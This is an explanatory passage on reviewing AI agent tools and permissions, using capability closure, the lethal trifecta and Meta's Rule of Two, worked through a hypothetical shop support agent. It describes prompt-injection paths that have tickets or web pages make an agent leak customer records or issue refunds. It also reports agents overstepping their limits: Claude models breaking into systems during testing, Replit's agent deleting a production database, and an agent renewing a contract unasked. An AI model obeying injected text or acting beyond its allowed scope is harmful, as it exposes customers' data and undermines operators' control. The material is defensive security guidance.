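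Half of the listings had evidence of shell access. The model classified 35% as able to read files, 31% as able to write files, 31% as able to send data over the network, and 13% as able to access credentials. About 70% had at least one elevated ability like these. Only 5.4% of listings looked malicious or suspicious, so a check for harmful intent would have passed most of the skills with broad abilities. Installing a skill gives the agent instructions for using the shell, files and keys already available in its session, but doesn't add any of these permissions.

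A skill's allowed-tools field pre-approves the tools it lists but doesn't restrict the skill to them. In at least one major agent, every unlisted tool remains available. Of the 6,061 listings with readable headers, only 770 declared any tools.

Most of those declarations were inaccurate. When the researchers compared them with the abilities the model had found, 457 listings (59%) left out at least one. Another 147 declared too much without leaving anything out, and 166 matched. The declaration field has no term for credential access, so the comparison ignored it. Earlier studies of phone apps found that developers usually asked for more permissions than they needed, but a phone app's permission list is binding, while a skill works just as well when its list is incomplete.

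The percentages depend heavily on the model's judgement. Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, built the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it. The sample excludes the most popular skills and those that nobody uses, so it doesn't represent either marketplace as a whole. In the sandbox, the researchers recorded shell use for only about one listing in twelve. They consider this a minimum, because a single run tries few of the things a skill can do. But in every such case where they also made a control run, shell use appeared in the control too, so the sandbox results can't confirm the estimate that half of the skills have shell access. The finding that allowed-tools doesn't confine a skill is firmer, since it comes from the format's specification and Anthropic's documentation.

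Li and colleagues contrast skills with ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier system that OpenAI closed in April 2024. A plugin could perform only the operations in its manifest, so a reviewer could learn its limits by reading the manifest. A skill's limits depend on where it runs, because the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code. A reviewer therefore can't copy a skill's entry from one deployment's inventory to another's.

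Pandey and colleagues suggest that someone other than a skill's author should describe its abilities, based on its files. In their hypothetical example, a skill uploads reports. The agent follows the skill's instructions and runs a script through the shell. The script reads a report, takes an access token from the agent's environment, and sends the report to an outside service. The inventory entry should list all four abilities and the evidence for each, so the next reviewer can check them.

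### Checking the list with harmless calls

Once the list is complete, the reviewer tries calls that should fail but would do no harm if they succeeded. She creates two test customers, gives each an order, and writes a ticket as the first customer. She then calls payment_status from that ticket for the second customer's order. If the server returns the status, it doesn't enforce the limit in the provider's description.

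She sends the call directly to the tool with the agent's credential. If she went through the agent, the model might not make a call that the server would have accepted, and she would wrongly conclude that the agent lacks access. She also checks that the second customer can see the order from their own ticket, since a mistyped order number could also make the call fail.

She doesn't test deletions or payments this way on live systems. To find out whether the payment key can issue refunds, she reads its scopes in the provider's settings, or uses the provider's test mode if it has one.

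Network access needs a separate test. She sends a harmless marker from the machine that runs the agent's tools to a web server the team controls, then looks for it in the server's log. She can't rely on the error message alone, because a firewall may block the reply after the request has left. She repeats the test with a domain-name lookup, which can carry text out even where web requests fail. She also tries fetch_url on a harmless page inside the company's network, since a tool that accepts any address may be able to open internal pages.

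Claude models broke into three organisations' systems in 2026 from misconfigured test machines that were supposed to have no internet access, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify network isolation before every cyber evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

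A successful call proves that the agent can reach a resource, but if a call fails, the agent may still be able to reach that resource by another route or on another day. The reviewer therefore records the date and the exact call next to each result.

### The shop's inventory at month 8

The live session shows six tools. The first half of the inventory covers what they can do.

| Tool | Effect | Data it touches | Where it can send or write | Who can undo it |
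|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | Read | Customers' tickets | Nowhere | Nothing to undo |
| search_help_pages | Read | The shop's help pages | Nowhere | Nothing to undo |
| reply_to_ticket | Change | The ticket and the text of the reply | The ticket's author | Nobody, once the reply has gone |
| lookup_customer | Read | Any customer's record | Nowhere | Nothing to undo |
| fetch_url | Read and send | Any web page | Any website, through the text of the address | Nobody, once the site has received the text |
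| payment_status | Read | Payment status of the author's own orders | The payment provider, which receives the order number | Nothing to undo |

The second half covers who controls the tools and the access behind them.

| Tool | Credential and scopes | Whose authority | Provider and version | Owner | Last use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | Ticket key: read and reply | The agent's own account | The shop, 1.4 | Support team lead | Today |
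| search_help_pages | None | None needed | The shop, 1.1 | Support team lead | Today |
| reply_to_ticket | Ticket key: read and reply | The agent's own account | The shop, 1.4 | Support team lead | Today |
| lookup_customer | Database key: read all records | A service account shared with the newsletter program | The shop, 2.0 | Head of customer records | Today |
| fetch_url | None | None needed | An open-source project, 0.9 | Nobody | Month 6 |
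| payment_status | Payment key: read payments and issue refunds | The shop's account with the payment provider | The payment provider, 3.2 | Finance manager | Today |

The payment key can already issue refunds, although the agent has no tool for it. Finance may have issued a standard key without knowing that an agent would use it. When the provider's update adds issue_refund in month 10, the tool will work immediately because the key will already have the permission. A reviewer who listed only the tools in month 8 would miss that permission.

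The inventory also shows that no one person has agreed to be responsible for fetch_url, the only tool that can contact any website, even though the support team asked for it.

### Common faults

The agent's lookup_customer tool and the newsletter program use the same key, and sharing keys is one of the most common faults. If an attacker used the key to copy customer records, the database log would show the service account but not which of the two programs made the request. Cancelling the key would also stop the newsletter, so staff might hesitate to do it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that attackers can steal keys when organisations share them between agents or leave them unchanged.

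Forgotten test credentials are harder to find because they may not be needed by any current tool. A team might create a powerful key for a two-week trial and leave it in the agent's settings when the trial ends. To find these keys, the reviewer gets a list of active keys from each system that issues them and matches each key to a line in the inventory. A leftover key can still be dangerous, since a skill's script may be able to read any key stored where the script runs.

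Listing a shell or a browser as a single tool hides more of what an agent can reach than any other mistake. Pandey and colleagues point out that an agent with a shell can do most of the other things on their list of abilities, so the shell's entry should include the folders it can read and change, the programs it can run, the keys stored on the machine, and the networks it can contact. For a browser, the reviewer lists every site where it is logged in and what each account can do there.

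The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to the whole file system. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. A reviewer could have seen that the logs were at risk if she had recorded that the agent can change or delete any file, rather than only that it installs updates.

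## Working out what the tools can do in combination

The inventory describes the shop's tools one at a time. At month 8, it shows that lookup_customer can read any customer's record and that fetch_url can send text to any website, but not that the agent can use both to send any customer's record to any website. With a few tools, the reviewer can work out such combinations in her head. Seven tools already make 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, so for a larger set she writes rules for how abilities combine and has a program apply them until it finds no new abilities.

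### Abilities, rules and closure

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes this method by representing a system as a capability hypergraph, which is a finite set V of abilities and a set of combination rules. Each rule (S, T) means that an agent with every ability in S also has every ability in T. An arrow in a hypergraph can start from several points at once, rather than only one as in an ordinary graph, so it can represent an outcome that needs two tools together.

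The capability closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the smallest set that contains A and satisfies every rule, meaning that if it contains all of a rule's S, it also contains all of that rule's T. The reviewer then chooses a set F of forbidden abilities. A starting set is safe if its closure contains nothing from F.

For the shop, she counts one basic ability per tool and writes five rules.

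| If the agent has both of these | It also has | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|
| lookup_customer and reply_to_ticket | Disclosure of a record to another customer | No |
| lookup_customer and fetch_url | Disclosure of a record to any site | No |
| read_ticket and disclosure to another customer | Disclosure to another customer at an outsider's command | Yes |
| read_ticket and disclosure to any site | Disclosure to any site at an outsider's command | Yes |
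| read_ticket and issue_refund | A refund at an outsider's command | Yes |

The two disclosure rules come from comparing two columns of the inventory: the data each tool touches and the places it can write to. She writes a rule wherever one tool reads a person's data and another can send text to someone else. The other three rules cover prompt injections in tickets. Without an outsider, the agent would disclose a record only by mistake. She leaves mistakes to testing and forbids only the outcomes that an outsider can instruct the agent to produce.

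### Computing the closure

Spera's algorithm keeps a counter for each rule, so it never has to go through all the pairs and groups of three.

1. Set each rule's counter to the number of abilities the rule requires.
2. Mark every starting ability as reached and put it on a to-do list.
3. Take one ability off the list and subtract 1 from the counter of every rule that requires it.
4. If a counter falls to 0, mark that rule's results as reached and put any new ones on the list.
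5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty. The closure is everything marked as reached.

At month 2 the list starts with four abilities, and all five counters stand at 2. The program first takes read_ticket off the list, which lowers the counters of the three rules about outsiders to 1. It then takes off search_help_pages, which no rule requires. Next, reply_to_ticket lowers the counter for disclosure to another customer to 1, and lookup_customer lowers it to 0, so the program adds that disclosure to the list. Taking the disclosure off the list completes another rule, which adds an outsider's ability to command the disclosure. No rule requires this last ability, so the program stops with six abilities.

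The running time grows in proportion to n + mk, where n is the number of abilities, m is the number of rules and k is the maximum number of requirements per rule. With all seven tools, the shop has 12 abilities and five rules with two requirements each, so the program takes 12 items off the list and subtracts from a counter ten times. A computer could process thousands of rules this way in well under a second.

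### The shop's closure, month by month

| Month | Tools added | New abilities from combinations | Abilities in total | Forbidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | read_ticket, search_help_pages, reply_to_ticket | None | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | lookup_customer | Disclosure to another customer, and the same at an outsider's command | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | fetch_url | Disclosure to any site, and the same at an outsider's command | 9 | 2 |
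| 8 | payment_status | None | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | issue_refund | A refund at an outsider's command | 12 | 3 |

The first forbidden outcome appears at month 2, three months before the web tool is added. A reviewer who thinks of data theft as an upload to a strange website could easily miss it, because the data leaves in an ordinary reply to the customer who wrote the malicious ticket.

The zero at launch depends on the ticket system letting the agent open only the ticket it is answering. If the agent could open other people's tickets too, read_ticket would give it their data, and it could have leaked that data from the first day.

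The counters also show which combinations are close to becoming possible. At month 8, every rule has taken effect except the one for refunds, whose counter stands at 1 because only issue_refund is missing. The inventory already shows that the payment key permits refunds. The reviewer can therefore see, two months before the provider's update, that a refund tool would complete a forbidden combination.

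### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Spera's main theorem is that two safe sets of abilities can be unsafe when combined. The proof needs three abilities: a is reading strangers' messages, b is issuing refunds, and f is issuing a refund at an outsider's command. The only rule is ({a, b}, {f}), and f is the only forbidden ability.

The rule requires both a and b. The set A = {a} lacks b, so cl(A) = {a} and A is safe. The set B = {b} lacks a, so cl(B) = {b} and B is also safe. Their union {a, b} meets both requirements, so its closure is {a, b, f}. The union is unsafe because this closure contains f.

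No smaller example exists. Neither safe set can contain f, so if there were only two abilities, both sets and their union could contain only the other one, and the union would be safe too. The rule also has to require two abilities together. If every rule required just one, f would trace back to a single starting ability in A or B, and the set containing that ability would already be unsafe.

Approving tools one by one therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole set is safe, however careful each approval is. In this model, starting with fewer abilities can never expand what the system can do, so every subset of a safe set is safe, and the reviewer can always withdraw a tool without creating a new forbidden outcome.

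Spera acknowledges that the effect is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians have known about it for decades, and security specialists have long studied how people gain privileges by combining permissions. He claims to have applied it to AI agents in a precise and usable form. The paper is a preprint, and Spera, its sole author, works for the company Minerva CQ. A footnote discloses a provisional patent on the paper's methods.

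The theorem and the algorithm are sound, but some of the paper's other results don't hold as stated. One concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if they lose any one ability. Spera claims that recognising such a set is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast algorithm, but a program needs only one closure run for the set itself and one for each version with an ability left out. A set of seven abilities therefore takes eight quick runs. Listing every minimal unsafe set is hard because there can be so many. If an outcome takes 20 steps and either of two tools can perform each step, more than a million combinations of tools lead to it.

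Spera also claims that the gain from added abilities is submodular, meaning that an ability adds less the more the agent already has. His own three-ability example contradicts this. Adding b to an empty set yields only b, but adding it to {a} also yields f. The same can happen with tools, so a reviewer can't assume that a new tool matters less for an agent that has many tools than for one that has few. Spera also states that determining whether any new ability emerges is P-complete, which suggests that spreading the work over many processors won't help much, but his proof covers only whether one particular ability is reachable.

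Spera analysed 900 task sequences from ToolBench and TaskBench, two public test sets for models that use tools, to measure how often steps depend on one another jointly. He found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of the sequences (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). TaskBench comes with labelled dependencies, but for ToolBench he relied on an automatic rule. Two people labelled a tenth of the sample by hand and agreed well (a kappa of 0.81), though their agreement doesn't establish how accurate the rule was. Spera concedes that the rule may count too many dependencies or too few, and his checks on two more test sets are still pending.

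These are also ordinary tasks. In Spera's example, a travel agent program can book a flight only when it has both a price and a visa check. The 42.6% is therefore evidence that rules with several requirements are common in agents' work, though it doesn't measure how often the combined result is dangerous. A reviewer who drew only one-to-one arrows would misrepresent many systems.

### Older results on access control

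Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked a similar question about operating systems in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They described a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and the permitted actions in the cells. Commands change the table. For example, a file's owner may give another user the right to read it. The researchers wanted to know whether commands could ever add a given right to a cell that didn't have it before.

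They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every possible set of commands. Their proof builds a table whose commands imitate the steps of an arbitrary computer program, so that the right appears only if the program finishes. Since no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish, none can tell whether the right will appear. The construction needs commands that create new objects, because the table must grow without limit. If nobody can create anything, the number of possible tables is finite and a program could in principle check them all.

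The take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder introduced in the same year, is much more restrictive. It represents users and files as points in a graph, with arrows for their rights. It allows only four kinds of change: taking a right that someone else holds, granting one, creating a new point, and removing a right. An algorithm can determine, in time proportional to the size of the graph, who could obtain a right, even though users can create new points.

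Capability closure is also easy to compute, because the list of abilities is fixed and the rules only add abilities. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) shows that computing it is equivalent to running a query in the simplest form of Datalog, an established database language. Database researchers have methods for updating such a result without starting again. When the shop adds fetch_url, for instance, the program can put that one ability on the to-do list and continue from the old counters. Removing a tool takes more work, because the agent may still reach an ability by another route.

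An agent that can open accounts, issue keys, write programs or start other agents can add to its own list of abilities. The reviewer can still compute a closure for the abilities she knows about, but it may not cover everything the agent could bring about.

### The lethal trifecta

Many teams will never write a set of rules, but they can use checks with only three questions. The best known is for the lethal trifecta, the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In terms of closure, this check is one rule with three requirements and one forbidden result.

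Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that people who mix tools from different sources can very easily end up with this combination. A tool that reads email supplies both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can send the user a message. The ways to get data out are "almost limitless", because any web request can carry it, including one that loads an image, and so can a link the user clicks.

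The shop's agent meets all three conditions from month 2 if the reviewer counts a reply to a customer as external communication. The result of the check then stays the same, even at month 5, when fetch_url extends the possible recipients from customers to anyone with a website, and at month 10, when the agent can pay out money. An agent with only read_ticket and issue_refund would pass the check, because it has no private data to leak.

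### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers harmful actions as well as leaks. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

If a task requires all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to approve what it does. Meta based the rule on the trifecta and on a guideline for Chromium browser programmers. The guideline, which Willison (2025) traces in *Chromium Docs* to 2019, allows code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

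Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant that an attacker tries to control through a spam message. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which removes [A], or run it in a test environment without real data, which removes [B]. To limit [C], the developer can let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

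Willison's *Prompt injection* series (2025) welcomed the rule because it covers more than data theft, which is all the trifecta covers. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every combination of two properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers access to any sensitive system, as well as private data, so an agent without [B] can make only changes that don't matter for security, such as those inside a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

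Whether the shop's refunds need supervision depends on that reply. An agent with read_ticket and issue_refund clearly has [A] and [C]. If the reviewer counts the payment system as sensitive, the agent also has [B] and needs supervision. If she takes [B] to mean only private data, she will let the agent pay refunds unsupervised on a stranger's instructions.

The rule also relies heavily on the person who approves the agent's actions. Meta cautions that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and nearly nine in ten of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

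### Toxic flow analysis

To find which tools are responsible, a team can use toxic flow analysis, which Snyk describes as a search through a graph of the agents, MCP servers, tools and outside systems. The program first maps which component can call which tool, what each tool can access, and where its output can go. It then marks where outsiders can influence the instructions, where the data is sensitive, and where a step crosses a trust boundary. Finally, it looks for paths that combine all three parts of the trifecta and scores them by factors such as how sensitive the data is and how easy the attack would be.

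At month 5, this search would give the shop's reviewer two separate findings, one path through reply_to_ticket and one through fetch_url. She could rank the second higher because it can reach anyone. But the search as Snyk describes it uses the trifecta's conditions, so it would not find the refunds at month 10. Snyk's description also includes no figures on how many dangerous paths the search finds or misses.

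All these checks start from an outsider's text, but an agent can also cause harm by mistake. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a production database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. The trifecta doesn't apply here, and Meta lists agents' mistakes among the problems its rule doesn't solve. A reviewer who uses closure can put "delete production data" on the forbidden list, and the check will then flag even a single tool that can do it. But she has to think of it first, and the shop's reviewer didn't include mistakes on her list.

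### The complaint that everything fails

Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, writes that people don't yet fully appreciate how much the trifecta restricts the use of agents. The shop's agent, for example, can't do customer support without reading customers' messages, consulting their records and replying to them, so from month 2 it fails both the trifecta and the Rule of Two. If most useful agents fail these tests, a team may start to ignore the results.

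Defenders of these checks reply that when an agent fails one, the team should add a control rather than abandon the agent. Under the Rule of Two, the shop could keep all its tools and have staff approve replies that draw on customer records. Snyk proposes blocking only the combination that creates a dangerous path and allowing other uses of the same tools. The team can also replace a broad tool with a narrower one, or use software that tracks where private data goes while the agent works.

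The reply is convincing for the shop, where changing one tool would remove both disclosures, but less so for agents that run unattended. Meta concedes that some of the most wanted uses, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective, will be hard to fit into its rule. The complaint is also right about the weakness of a yes-or-no check, which treats a support agent that could leak one record to one customer the same as an agent that could publish the whole database. Closure and toxic flow analysis avoid this by listing each outcome and the tools that make it possible, so a team can decide which outcomes to fix first.

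### How common risky combinations are

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) has the best count of risky tools. The researchers collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools from two public hosting sites and a well-known list, and looked for the three parts of the trifecta. A language model labeled the tools from their descriptions, three human reviewers checked the labels, and the researchers ran the suspicious tools to see whether they worked as described. Based on the descriptions, 5,666 tools looked risky. The tests confirmed 1,062 of them (8.7% of all the tools), on 370 servers (27.2% of all the servers).

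Most of these tools did only one of the three things. The researchers confirmed 487 that bring in outside text, 406 that read private data and 190 that send data out, and 19 tools were in more than one group. Only two servers in the collection had all three abilities.

The true numbers are probably higher. About 30% of the servers required access tokens for services where the researchers couldn't register, and others needed complicated setup or failed to run. Servers for workplace email and documents often require such tokens and are also likely to combine private data with messages from strangers. The collection was also limited to servers that a user can start with a single standard command.

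The vendor Noma Security found a far higher share. According to Help Net Security, it analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills, and half of the servers able to communicate externally also had untrusted input and access to sensitive data. Zhao and colleagues found this combination in only 2 of 96 such servers. Popular servers may bundle more functions than average, and Noma may have accepted a description as sufficient evidence. The article doesn't explain how Noma classified the tools, so the company's figure can't replace the independent count.

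Neither figure measures how many agents have a risky combination, because agents usually connect to several servers. Zhao and colleagues found 128 servers that bring in outside text, 155 that read private data and 96 that send data out. There are about 1.9 million ways to choose one of each. A team can assemble the trifecta from servers that each look harmless, and a check on individual servers will miss nearly all such cases. Nobody has published a comparable count for agents in use.

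### Missing rules and general tools

A closure is only as complete as the rules someone writes for it. If a rule is missing, the program can report an unsafe set of tools as safe, without warning. The shop's five rules have this kind of gap because the reviewer treated only tickets as text from outsiders, although web pages can also contain prompt injections. From month 8, when payment_status joins fetch_url, a malicious page could direct the agent, while it answers a customer, to put that customer's payment status into a web address and send it to the page's owner. Adding two rules to cover this would raise that month's totals from 10 abilities to 12 and from two forbidden outcomes to three.

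Published lists of attacks can help a reviewer find missing rules. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes chains such as a database query followed by an email. It also lists chains that encode, compress or split data so that filters don't recognise it, so a tool that only converts text from one format to another should have a rule, even though it can't read private data or send anything.

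Too many rules cause a different problem because closure treats an ability as either present or absent. A refund of £5 counts the same as one of £5,000 unless the reviewer enters them as separate abilities. Closure also doesn't account for how likely the agent is to use a combination. Zhao and colleagues tried ten risky combinations in the coding program Cursor, ten times each. Closure would give the same result for all ten, but nine leaked data at least once and only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded.

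The method is least informative when the agent has a shell or a browser. Zhao and colleagues describe one tool, execute-command, that can fetch a malicious page, read a private file and send its contents away. If a reviewer assumes such a tool has every ability it could have on any machine, the closure contains almost every forbidden outcome from the start, and later additions appear to change nothing.

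The answer is more useful if she enters only what the inventory lists for the shell on the machine where it runs. If that machine holds no customer data and can reach only one internal server, she leaves out reading customer records and contacting outside sites. A new tool that adds either ability will then show up as a change.

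## Reviewing a proposed new tool or permission

In months 2, 5 and 8, the shop's reviewer judged whether each new tool was acceptable on its own. With an inventory and a closure, she can now judge whether the whole agent would still be acceptable with the tool added. To do that, she has to hear about every change that matters, including the many that don't involve a new tool.

### Which changes need a review

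| Change | Example | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | A team adds a calendar | Every combination that includes the tool |
| A wider scope on an existing credential | A key for one folder becomes a key for the whole drive | The data behind a tool that looks the same |
| A new kind of data, or a new destination | Customer records start to include dates of birth | What the agent can disclose, and to whom |
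| A new source of outside text | The agent starts to read product reviews | Who can slip instructions to the agent |
| A move from reading to changing | An agent that shows addresses can now correct them | Damage that someone has to undo |
| The removal of a human approval | Staff stop checking replies before they go out | What the agent can finish by itself |
| A new model | The team switches to a stronger one | How likely the agent is to use a combination |

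Microsoft describes how companies miss an agent's shift from reading data to changing it. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job is only to look things up. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. Nobody redesigns the role, and the team grants more access than it intended. Microsoft recommends requiring a new approval whenever a workflow changes materially.

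OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, also covers changes in where the agent runs. If a team moves a coding agent from a sealed container to a developer's laptop, the agent's shell can read whatever is on the laptop, even though its list of tools stays the same.

Removing an approval changes an agent's "maximum completed effect", OpenAI's term for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. The closure may stay the same, because the agent has the same tools as before. But if staff stop checking every reply, for example, the agent can send a message that leaks a customer's record, when previously it could only draft one.

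Replacing the model also leaves the closure unchanged, but if the reviewer accepted a risk because the old model tended to fail, she has to decide again whether to accept it.

All of this depends on someone at the company telling her about the change. She won't know about a provider's update unless she has a way to detect it.

### Light and full review

OpenAI and Microsoft call for a new review after "meaningful" or "material" changes but don't set a threshold, so each company has to choose one. A workable rule is to give a new tool a light review if it adds nothing to the closure except itself, brings in no new outside text, sends nothing to a new destination, and changes nothing that someone might have to undo. Every other tool gets a full review. In a light review, the team fills in the tool's line in the inventory, a program recomputes the closure, and the tool's owner signs off.

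At the shop, a tool that searches the product catalogue would qualify for a light review as long as staff write all the text in the catalogue. lookup_customer and fetch_url wouldn't, because each completes a forbidden combination. Under the reviewer's original five rules, payment_status adds only itself to the closure, but it gets a full review because it sends order numbers to a new destination, the payment provider. In that review, she would find that its key can issue refunds. If she had sorted the requests by whether a tool seems to read or write, lookup_customer, fetch_url and payment_status would all have had a light review.

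Setting the threshold for a full review too low wastes reviewers' time. For example, if a larger company gets 40 requests a month and gives each a four-hour full review, the reviews take 160 hours, which is one person's full-time job. If only eight need a full review and the rest take fifteen minutes each, the total falls to 40 hours. A reviewer who sees mostly harmless requests may also start to approve them by habit.

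If the bar for full review is too high, dangerous combinations get approved with only a signature. This is harder to notice than a bar that is too low, because teams complain about delays immediately, but nobody complains about a combination that hasn't been exploited yet. The reviewer can check for it each quarter by fully reviewing a few randomly chosen cases that got only a light review. The bar is too high if she would have restricted any of them, and it may be too low if nearly all her full reviews end in unconditional approval.

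### The difference in effective capability

Programmers review a change to software by reading the lines it adds and removes. A new tool may add very few lines. When the team asked for fetch_url in month 5, the change to the agent's settings might have been a single line with the tool's name. The reviewer needs to see both that line and how it changes what the agent can do.

| | Before fetch_url | After fetch_url |
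|---|---|---|
| Tools | 4 | 5 |
| Abilities, including combinations | 6 | 9 |
| Forbidden outcomes | 1 | 2 |
| Sources of outside text | Tickets | Tickets and any web page |
| Destinations | The ticket's author | The ticket's author and any website |
| Most serious outcome without another decision | A customer receives other customers' records | Anyone with a website receives customers' records |

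Below the table, the reviewer needs a list that names each new ability. In this example, the agent could now fetch a page, disclose a record to any site, and disclose a record at an outsider's command. For actions with serious consequences, OpenAI similarly advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, "not merely the name of a familiar service".

A program should produce this comparison from the inventory and the rules, because the team that wants the tool is likely to describe only the use it has in mind. For example, the team might describe fetch_url on the form as a way to check deliveries. The reviewer still needs the tool's code or settings to check its inventory entry, since an error there would make the comparison wrong.

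The document should also list any permission that no tool uses yet, such as the payment key's permission to issue refunds.

### Questions for the reviewer

OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, traces agents' damaging actions to three root causes in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*: unneeded functions, unneeded permissions, and too much freedom to act without a check. The reviewer can cover all three with seven questions, starting with the one most likely to end the review early.

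1. Which task needs the tool, and could the agent do that task with what it already has? If nobody can name a task, she refuses.
2. Does the tool include functions that the task doesn't need? OWASP's example is a connector chosen for reading documents that can also modify and delete them.
3. What does the change add to the closure, and is any of it forbidden?
4. Who can write text that the agent will read in the same session, and who can see what it sends out?
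5. Whose permissions does the tool use, and does the outside system check them on every call?
6. What can the agent finish before someone else has to decide, and who can undo it?
7. Who owns the tool, does the owner of the data agree, and when does the access end?

The first question matters even when a tool has strict limits. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the agent's work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but a renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. A reviewer who asked only about spending limits would have approved the tool without noticing this problem.

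### The possible decisions

A reviewer can often remove a danger in several ways. OWASP describes an assistant that summarises a user's email through a connector that can also send messages. A malicious email could make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer can use a connector that only reads mail, sign in with a credential that only permits reading, or require the user to press "send" on every message.

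The simplest decision is to refuse the tool, which is appropriate when no task requires it. OpenAI advises telling people which limit blocked them and what evidence would justify an exception, so that they know what to change.

More often the reviewer narrows the tool. An agent that has to save its output to a file doesn't need a shell, and OWASP recommends a tool that only writes files. She can also narrow the credential. A shopping assistant that recommends products may need to read only one table of the database, so its account shouldn't be able to read the others or change anything. These limits work whatever the model does, but someone has to build and maintain the narrower tool.

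If a task needs a dangerous combination of tools or permissions, the reviewer can split the agent in two. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. For refunds, one agent could read the ticket and pass on only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. A second agent could then issue the refund without seeing the customer's words. The split would achieve little if the first agent could pass on free text, because that text could contain an injected instruction. A customer might still trick the first agent into sending a false request, so the second has to check each request against the shop's order records.

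Requiring human approval for some actions lets the agent keep its tools. The agencies recommend it where an error would have serious consequences, for example before an agent deletes critical records or sends data out of the network. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. But approving one action doesn't control the others. OpenAI points out that even when a person checks an outgoing message, the agent may already have read a sensitive record and could still disclose it by another permitted route. Since people tend to approve frequent requests by habit, the reviewer should require approval for only a few actions.

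Finally, she can grant access for a fixed time. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice, so the credential has to stop working on the chosen date. The agencies would also forbid agents from changing their own privileges. A time limit shortens the period in which something can go wrong, but until the wider access expires, the agent can use all of it.

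### Two decisions at the shop

Under all seven rules, including the two for instructions hidden in web pages, the month 8 agent has 12 abilities and can reach three forbidden outcomes. Two of the three outcomes involve customer records and two involve fetch_url, so she reopens the approvals of lookup_customer and fetch_url.

She narrows lookup_customer first. To answer a ticket, the agent normally needs only the record of the person who wrote it. The team changes the tool so that the agent's software attaches the open ticket's number to each call, where the model can't alter it. The records server looks up the ticket's author and returns only that person's record. If the model supplied the customer's name instead, an attacker could write a ticket instructing it to supply someone else's. OWASP likewise recommends that outside systems check authorisation themselves and act with the particular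 user's rights, rather than rely on the model to decide what is allowed.

A reply now goes to the ticket's author and can contain only that author's data, so it can't reveal one customer's data to another. An attacker who writes a malicious ticket can expose only their own record.

However, the agent can still fetch web pages written by other people. Suppose a customer receives a fake delivery message, pastes its link into a ticket and asks whether the message is genuine. The agent fetches the page, which contains an instruction to open a second URL with the customer's name, home address and payment status in it. If the agent follows the instruction, the scammer can read these details in the website's log. The first change therefore still allows two forbidden outcomes: someone who controls a web page can obtain the current customer's record and her payment status.

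To remove them, the reviewer looks at fetch_url. OWASP advises against open-ended tools where possible and gives fetching a URL as an example. According to the security firm Citadelo, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list also warns against unrestricted URL fetching. The shop's agent last used the tool in month 6, so the reviewer could withdraw it. But the support team still wants the agent to tell customers where their parcels are, so she asks for a tool that does only that.

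The new tool, carrier_status, takes an order number, and the server checks that the order belongs to the ticket's author. The tool contacts only the shop's delivery companies, at fixed hosts (the named machines behind a web address), and does not follow redirects to any other host, so the agent cannot use it to send data to arbitrary sites. It returns only a date and one of a few set phrases, such as "out for delivery", because free text from a delivery company's page could also contain instructions.

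| Month 8 agent, under all seven rules | Abilities | Forbidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 | 3 |
| Only lookup_customer limited to the ticket's author | 10 | 2 |
| Only fetch_url replaced with carrier_status | 8 | 1 |
| Both changes | 6 | 0 |

With both changes, the agent has six tools and no dangerous combinations, so it has six abilities, one for each tool. If only fetch_url were replaced, the agent could still disclose a customer's record to other customers by putting it in a reply.

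After these two changes, the agent can no longer look up a manufacturer's manual online or find an order that a customer placed under a different account, so staff have to take over those tickets. Neither change affects the payment key, which can still issue refunds. If the payment provider offers a key that only reads payments, the reviewer can ask finance for one.

### What official guidance recommends

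OWASP's lists and the agencies' guidance are not legally binding. Neither sets out a formal procedure for adding a tool, but both contain recommendations that apply when adding one.

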